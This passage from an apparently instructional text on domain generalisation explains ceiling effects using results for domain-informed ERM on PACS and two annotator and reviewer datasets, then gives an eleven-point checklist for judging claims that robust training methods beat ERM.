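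More seeds also can't make up for a lack of test domains. Fifteen runs on PACS sketches give a precise estimate of the gain on those sketches, but little evidence of how much it would vary across other unfamiliar styles.

### When a strong model leaves no room

A careful comparison can still find no gain because the baseline is already close to perfect. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, tested a method called domain-informed ERM, which gives the classifier a description $m$ of the domain along with the input $x$. For PACS, $m$ is a phrase such as "a pencil sketch", turned into a vector by a language model. They froze the image encoder and trained a linear classifier on the two vectors together:

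$$s_k = a_k^\top x + b_k^\top m + c_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for class $k$. The description is the same for every image in a domain, so the middle term can only shift each class's score by a fixed amount within that domain. At test time, the method uses a description of the unseen domain, which is slightly more information than ordinary domain generalisation allows.

| Frozen encoder | ERM (%) | With domain description (%) | Added gain | Share of errors removed |
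| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 94.98 | 95.37 | 0.39 | 8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 96.70 | 96.79 | 0.09 | 3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.59 | 98.59 | 0.00 | 0% |
| DINOv2, small | 87.63 | 89.04 | 1.41 | 11% |
| DINOv2, large | 96.08 | 96.34 | 0.26 | 7% |
| DINOv3, small | 91.67 | 93.30 | 1.63 | 20% |
| DINOv3, large | 95.40 | 96.20 | 0.80 | 17% |

On PACS, ordinary ERM with CLIP ViT-L/14 reaches 98.6 per cent, so even a perfect method could add only 1.4 points. The best published result that Zhu and colleagues list, from PromptStyler with a CLIP model of the same size, is also 98.6. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about either method from this score. In other experiments too, robust methods' leads over a linear probe shrank on stronger networks, and PACS is easier still for CLIP because its training data included web images in all of the benchmark's styles.

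The share of errors removed helps to distinguish a ceiling effect from a real loss of effectiveness. For DINOv3, the gain halved between the small and large encoders, but the method still removed nearly a fifth of the errors, so most of the decline reflects having fewer errors to fix. A ceiling effect wouldn't explain the loss for CLIP, where the share fell to zero, or in the invented example, where it fell from 13 per cent with full fine-tuning to 4 per cent with LoRA. These shares become unreliable when only a few errors remain, some of which may be due to wrong labels.

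Zhu and colleagues have another explanation for the small gains on PACS. A horse is labelled a horse in every style, so a single rule can classify all the domains correctly, and a sufficiently flexible model doesn't need the description. They expect more benefit where the correct answer depends on the domain, as when different people judge the same sentence differently. They tested this on two language datasets, using both fine-tuned models and frozen features. In one, the task is to predict how positive a particular annotator found a sentence, given that person's demographic profile. In the other, the task is to predict how many stars a reviewer gave a product, given other reviews by the same person.

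| Trained part | Annotators: ERM → domain-informed (%) | Gain | Reviewers: ERM → domain-informed (%) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuned language model | 49.1 → 90.5 | 41.4 | 72.2 → 73.4 | 1.2 |
| Small neural network on frozen features | 53.9 → 83.4 | 29.5 | 73.0 → 73.2 | 0.2 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 43.1 → 43.9 | 0.9 | 72.1 → 73.2 | 1.1 |

The annotator column comes close to the design recommended here, although the fine-tuned and frozen models differ. A small nonlinear module kept most of the gain and a linear one kept almost none, though there was plenty of room for improvement in both cases. A linear classifier can learn that some people give higher ratings overall, but not that people react differently to particular sentences. The module's form limited the gain, so testing only the linear classifier would have wrongly suggested that the method had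 little to offer.

The 41-point gain needs checking because part of it could come from recognising annotators who also appeared in training. Each profile has 12 items, which may be enough to identify a person, and it is unclear from the published description of the data whether the training and test annotators overlap. On the same data, Group DRO tied with ERM at 49.1 per cent, and CORAL and IRM scored slightly lower.

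### A checklist for reading a claim

1. Look for ERM with the same pretrained model and the same trained parameters. If it is missing, the paper hasn't measured an added gain, however large the reported improvement.
2. Find the gain under full fine-tuning, if the claim is that a classical method "carries over". Check that the fully fine-tuned baseline is competitive with other published results for that model.
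3. Compare the result with zero-shot and linear-probe scores, and with a larger prompted model if one is a practical alternative.
4. Count the settings that each method tried, including the extra values of a penalty weight or radius. Be suspicious of one learning rate for everything, and of baselines run with default settings.
5. Identify the rule that chose the final model and the stopping point. Treat scores selected on the target as a separate category, and never subtract a baseline selected in another way.
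6. List everything the method knew about the test domain or the groups, such as style descriptions, unlabelled test images or group labels for validation. The baseline should have had the same information.
7. Check whether the penalty can change the trained parameters at all, and whether tuning set its weight close to zero. In either case, the "robust" method is ERM under another name.
8. Divide the gain by the standard error of the difference. If the paper gives only a standard deviation $s$ over $n$ runs, $s\sqrt{2/n}$ is a reasonable estimate. A single run per method can't support a claim about one or two points.
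9. Work out how many errors the baseline left. A tie at 98 per cent is uninformative, and so is a tie on a test set whose style the pretrained model already knows well.
10. Read the scores for each dataset as well as the average. If one dataset supplies most of the gain, the claim should be about data of that kind.
11. When a paper says that two methods are equivalent, look for a margin fixed in advance and an interval that fits inside it. "No significant difference" after three runs usually means that the experiment couldn't tell.
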